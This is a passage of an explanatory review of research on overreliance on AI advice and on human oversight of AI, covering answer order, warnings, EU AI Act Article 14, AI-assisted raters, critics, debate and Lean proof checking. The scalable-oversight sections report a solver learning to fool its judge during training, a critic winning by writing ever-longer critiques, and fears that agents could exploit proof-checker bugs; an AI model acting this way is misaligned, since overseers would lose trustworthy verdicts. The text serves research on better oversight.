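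People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than those who considered changes. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no forced questions, so the experiment is weak evidence that the questions helped. There was no sign that the questions increased unwarranted rejection. The paper's statistical model also contradicts its raw figures, perhaps because of a coding error, by giving people who looked for assumptions lower odds of accurate feedback. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate.

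In *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) still recommend that product designers use cognitive forcing as one way to signal when an answer needs checking. The Microsoft guidance based on their work warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them on users.

### Answering before or after the AI

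Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first opinion or number they see. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that anchoring occurs more often when people see the AI's recommendation first than when they make a provisional decision first.

The effect also occurs on questions with no right answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of product reviews swayed people's opinions more when shown before the customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either position.

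*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the clearest recent test of whether it matters if people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched the choices of an expert panel, and half contained a plausible mistake. One scenario described a student who seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

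When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own judgement before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of ending up with the experts' choice, compared with trainees who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

That possible loss matters if the AI is usually right. Suppose people who see the advice first choose correctly 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% when it is good. By Yan's odds ratios, answering first would raise the 40% to 56% and lower the 80% to about 77%. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 83% of the time. But the loss is uncertain, since the experiment's confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a gain of two. Yan warns that the result does not show that the two orders work equally well when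 the advice is good.

These effects have two plausible explanations. People who have already answered can compare the AI's answer with their own, so they may notice a conflict with the evidence, which would help them tell good advice from bad. They may also have become attached to their answer, which would make them resist good and bad advice alike. Yan did not measure either.

Whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own doesn't always matter much. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the order made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores, but those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on their final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on veterinary imaging, researchers expected people who saw the AI's findings first to anchor on them, but found very little anchoring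 for findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal.

Asking the person to answer first can also make the AI's analysis less independent. Everett and colleagues had some physicians paste their own diagnoses into the chat before the AI gave an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. A system could keep the two opinions independent by producing its analysis before it receives the physician's answer and showing the analysis afterwards.

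Answering before the AI does is also less useful to someone who has no idea what the answer is. The Swiss patient with double vision, however, suspected a stroke before he asked ChatGPT. Writing that down might have helped him notice that the reply did not mention stroke.

### Warnings, accuracy figures and training

The simplest remedy is a warning. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group saw a reminder under each piece of advice that they should verify it because the model might not know the full context. This was the only intervention that improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice on the reasoning questions. It did not improve that ratio on the jar task, and it made no significant difference to accuracy on either task.

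Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer, right or wrong. The reminder also told people to verify the advice without giving them a way to do so. Some people may be unable to disregard advice even when they try. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people's decisions shifted towards an AI's judgements even though the researchers had told them to ignore the AI.

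Telling people how accurate an AI is changes how much they follow it. In an earlier study by Kokje and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more when told it was highly accurate and less when told it was not, although its real accuracy stayed the same. A true accuracy figure can therefore help someone who trusts an AI far too much or too little, but they can't use it to work out which answers to reject.

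There is little direct evidence that short training courses work. In the trial described earlier, a 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from ChatGPT's errors. Buçinca and colleagues review research on medical diagnosis which suggests that interrupting doctors as they decide improves accuracy more than teaching them about cognitive biases beforehand. Training may be more useful if it shows people where a particular system tends to fail, so they can look for those errors.

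### Coloured lights for doctors in Lahore

A warning that varies from answer to answer can work better than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a warning with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of them.

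Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set realistic expectations. The other was a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three AI models. The trial's registration (NCT07328815), as listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the planned rule:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
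| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the more encouraging results for a remedy of this kind, but the published summary combines the scores for sound and flawed recommendations. If the cues made no difference on the three sound ones, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they also made doctors doubt sound advice, the gain on the flawed ones was larger, and the average hides some unwarranted rejection. This may well have happened, because three models will seldom all be 100% confident, so much of the sound advice may have come with an orange or red light. The trial also tested both cues together, so it is unclear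 which one helped.

The lights were a second opinion from other AI models, so they could help only if those models detected the errors, which the researchers had inserted deliberately. Models may be worse at detecting mistakes that they would make themselves, and those are the mistakes a doctor would need the lights to flag in ordinary use.

### Making a person responsible

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

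When a system identifies people from a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates in the 2024 text may therefore be out of date, so a company needs to check the current version of the Act to see when the duty begins.

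Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias but does not specify what share of errors they must catch. An overseer who knows about this bias may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

Giving someone responsibility may not make them more accurate either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 doctors in four groups diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and then made a final diagnosis.

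| What the researchers told the doctors | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They and the AI's developers were equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Their responsibility, with a reminder whenever they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. The low score for shared responsibility could be due to chance, but the improvement from the reminders probably was not. Doctors who got reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than those who heard nothing about responsibility, so some of the gain may have come from accepting correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. The study had only 24 doctors per group and no real patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The reminders also couldn't help when a doctor and the AI made the same error, because the system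 moved straight to the next case when they agreed.

### Whether reviewers can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they assume abilities people mostly lack. Reviewers cannot reliably judge an algorithm's output, so they do not provide the protection that the policies promise. Requiring human review can also make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and reviewers can end up taking the blame for its errors.

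Experiments that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019 support the first part of this argument. Online participants used an algorithm's risk estimate to help predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, or whether borrowers would repay a loan. No matter how the researchers presented the estimate, participants were poor at judging its accuracy and their own. They did not rely on it more when it performed better, and they used it in biased ways. The procedure did make some difference, because Buçinca and colleagues report that people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the estimate.

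A more recent experiment shows that letting people override an AI can make results worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI was right on 75 of every 100 answers. People overrode about 21 of its correct answers and 10 of its wrong ones, which lowered accuracy from 75% to about 64%. They overrode wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones (39% against 28%), but the difference was too small to offset the larger number of correct answers.

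One reply to Green is that the people in these experiments had poorly designed roles. Most crowd workers have no training in bail or lending, while a professional reviewer could have relevant knowledge, enough time and the authority to reject an answer without having to justify the delay. The law students who reviewed debt cases had training, time and links to the evidence, and they did slightly better than the AI assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The reply is less convincing for experts in general, because in several experiments specialists also rejected too many correct answers.

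Time is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Suppose a reviewer has 200 AI decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, and four of them are wrong. That leaves 2.4 minutes per decision. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check only 48, and if those are chosen at random, they will include about one of the four errors. If a warning signal put three of the errors among those 48, the reviewer could catch all three in the same time. An employer who wants reviewers to catch more errors has to hire more reviewers, find a better signal or use the AI for fewer decisions.

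Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence its planned form of oversight works, and then submit both to public review. This is compatible with the reply, because an agency that has designed the role well should be able to demonstrate it. The agency could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work and record how many wrong outputs they correct and how many correct ones they reject. Such a test requires somebody who knows the right answers, and it covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought to include.

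## Can people oversee AI work that exceeds their knowledge?

AI developers often have no answer key for the work they need to assess. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. For such work, training and testing depend on somebody judging whether the output is good.

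People oversee AI systems by comparing their answers during training, writing the principles that a second AI uses to compare them, and deciding whether a model's behaviour in a safety test was harmful. If they know less than the system, they may reward convincing errors. A rater's mistake spreads further than that of a patient who accepts a wrong answer and mostly harms himself, because it helps to train a model that may repeat the error to millions of people.

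Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. To study it on questions with known answers, they hide information from the judges or recruit judges who don't know the subject.

### Raters with an AI assistant

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without AI, and three judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

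- **Candidate answers:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three likely answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without its confidence.
- **Subtasks:** Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then proposed a final answer for the rater to review.

People without AI were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet on 65.3%. The gap was small partly because the researchers had left out tasks that AI already did well. The study therefore tests ordinary people on hard oversight tasks, and is weaker evidence about people overseeing a system far more capable than they are.

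The table compares people with and without help. "The model" is Sonnet answering alone in the first column of figures and Gemini answering alone in the second.

| Human accuracy | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

People with candidate answers corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors but kept more of its correct answers, so overall accuracy barely changed. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People without help would be right on about 127 of those, and people with candidate answers on about 71. This is bad for oversight, because the person is there to catch the model's errors. Out of every 100 detailed robot plans that were unsafe, people wrongly approved about 10 without help, 19 with candidate answers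 and 15 with subtasks.

Seeing alternatives did not keep people from choosing wrong answers. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies. They didn't know which candidate was the favourite, so either the reasons did much to persuade them, or people and the model tended to favour the same wrong answers. The subtask method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture Gemini filled in 96% of the parts.

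In one case, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three raters without AI help chose that reply, as the original user had. Both models' output described the film as irrelevant, and all six raters with AI help chose the other reply. The film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the models had access to.

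Assistance may not have caused the whole drop in corrections. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. All the unaided judgements on the robot tasks came from only 11 people. On two sets of factual questions, the models answering alone could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters did not always see the answer counted as the model's in the table. Still, following a model more closely would produce this pattern, and randomised experiments have found the same thing with other kinds of AI advice.

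### Choosing between the person and the model

Unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, so a perfect chooser, which picked the right answer whenever either side had it, would score 78.0%. If the people had seen candidate answers first, the same chooser would reach only about 72%, because they would have been right on fewer of the items Sonnet got wrong.

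A real system should not be expected to reach 78%, because that figure counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, random guesses would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, and a perfect chooser would pick the guess each time it was right. But people did contribute some real knowledge. On one group of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. People also needlessly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet needlessly refused one that people accepted.

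Shi and colleagues tried to build a router that chooses between a person's answer and a model's using signals available without an answer key. They tested 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone. Some combinations did produce small gains. On the items set aside for testing, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect router.

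The main difficulty was that confidence poorly predicts who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was about 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and about 64% for agreement among the three raters. A router based on confidence also keeps the model's most confident errors. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule kept Sonnet's answer when Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, which lost 39 human corrections. One rule fitted for Gemini chose Gemini every time, and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

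Another router used only the question to predict whether it suited a person or a model. It recovered more human corrections but also replaced more of the model's correct answers. Its rules came from an earlier study on other tasks and did not carry over well.

Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. This keeps raters' judgement more independent, but they still have to understand the evidence.

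### Critiques written by a second AI

Someone who can't find an error may still recognise it once it is pointed out. In the simplest version of this idea, one model answers a question, a second model writes a critique of the answer, and a judge reads both and decides whether to accept the answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also invented flaws, which could lead a judge to reject good work. In the code study, people working with the critic did better than people working without it but, according to Shi and colleagues, no better than the critic alone.

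Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models in place of human judges on programming and logic problems with known answers. A critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Adding the critic clearly improved verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This means they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which most remedies for overreliance fail to achieve.

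In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer far less often when there was a critique, summarising the critique instead. This may explain why the critic did not help, but with only five pairings it is just a reasonable guess. Before relying on a critic, people could easily test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

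### Debate

A critic may be wrong too, so perhaps the first model should be able to reply. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an AI trained to win debates would learn that honesty is the best way to win, because its opponent would expose its lies.

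Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people in all the roles, many of them from a university debating team. The question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending an assigned answer.
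3. The judge commented and updated the probabilities, and the debaters replied. Each speech had up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software confirmed as genuine.
4. The judge either asked for another round or ended the debate.

The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This penalized false confidence heavily. A judge who stopped at 50% scored −1 whichever answer was right, while one who stopped at 90% on an answer scored −0.15 if it was right and −3.32 if it was wrong.

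The researchers compared debate with a lone adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as debaters and people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with no hidden text to quote from.

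| Human judges' accuracy | Debaters | After debate | After a lone adviser | Without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% (debate group), 51.3% (adviser group) |

The first two experiments are encouraging. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a debater, debate did no better than a lone adviser, but the later models used by Khan and colleagues argued well enough for debate to help. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. With an AI as judge, this made verdicts more accurate in debates and less accurate with a lone adviser. This result is the best evidence for the theory behind debate, since it suggests that rewarding a model for persuasion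 can also reward it for being truthful when it faces an opponent.

However, a lone adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. If an ordinary chatbot were right 95% of the time on these questions, a judge who accepted all its answers would do better than both debate groups. The comparison is more relevant to a developer who fears that a model will mislead its raters than to a user choosing between a debate and a plain answer.

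Hiding the story also made the judge's work easier than usual. A judge who trusts the quotations can decide many questions by reading them, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the whole text.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without such quotations and found much weaker results. Accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate, but it started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a mistaken view of the topic. If the debate had only made people doubt their first answer and guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The final 57.6%, from what appear to be 92 people, is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% in the adviser group.

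Combining several judges' verdicts seems to help. When Carro and colleagues weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, the accuracy of the combined verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

### When debates and critiques mislead the judge

Debate can still fail when the judge can rely on quotations, if the honest side argues badly or the judge stops too soon. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge ended the debate after one round or just after changing which side they favored, before either debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. More skilled debaters and better-trained judges could reduce these errors.

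Arguments are a harder problem when they contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find in the time available. Theorists have proposed more elaborate forms of debate for such arguments, but the experiments with people have not tested them. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate. In every game, oversight succeeded less often as the system became stronger relative to its overseer.

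Developers would like weaker AI models to judge most debates, because people cannot read millions of them. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not consistently help such judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

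Kenton and colleagues had better results when they used a critic throughout training. One model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions as an opponent, while a weaker model judged which side had won. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

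The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. The researchers could see the problem because they had an answer key, which developers would lack on the tasks where they most need a critic.

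### A proof that a machine can check

In some fields, a mechanical check can replace a person's judgment of the content. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs that a program can check. Its kernel, a small piece of software, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need 197 days to finish. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct, on four grounds:

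- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

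*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains logs of the checks run on the proof. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an extra axiom could assume the result the proof is supposed to show. One independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

Hardwig's layman could defer to an expert only if the chain of deference ended with somebody who had the evidence. But nobody has to have read a formal proof that a proof assistant's kernel has checked. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. The AI's fluency and confidence don't matter either, because they don't affect the kernel's check.

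People do have to trust the kernel, the program that checks Lean's proofs, and AI made that harder in 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents had become very effective at finding software bugs, including bugs in the kernel. Some users feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he supervised Claude in writing a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and it assumes that standard set theory is consistent. But a false proof would now have to get past several separately written programs.

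### What people still have to judge

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

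In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous. If someone wrote "if *n* ≥ 3 and *n* ≤ 2", no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

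For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof. Other theorems are harder to state formally. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

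A reader can also overrely on the words "checked in Lean" by assuming that the code proves a paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result.

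The same limit applies to software. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, and AI has made such proofs much easier to write. But if the specification for a billing program omits refunds, a program that doesn't handle them can still pass. To catch that error, the programmers who missed it in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues would have had to think of refunds when writing the specification or when testing the code.

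Most questions cannot be settled by a formal proof. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone has to examine a patient with double vision to learn whether the premises are true of him. Medicine also has no agreed set of axioms from which to derive a diagnosis. Whether a summary leaves out something important, or a research plan is worth funding, depends on what people care about, and they may disagree. Software can check parts of such work, such as whether the figures in a budget add up, but a person still has to decide whether the budget has the right items in it.
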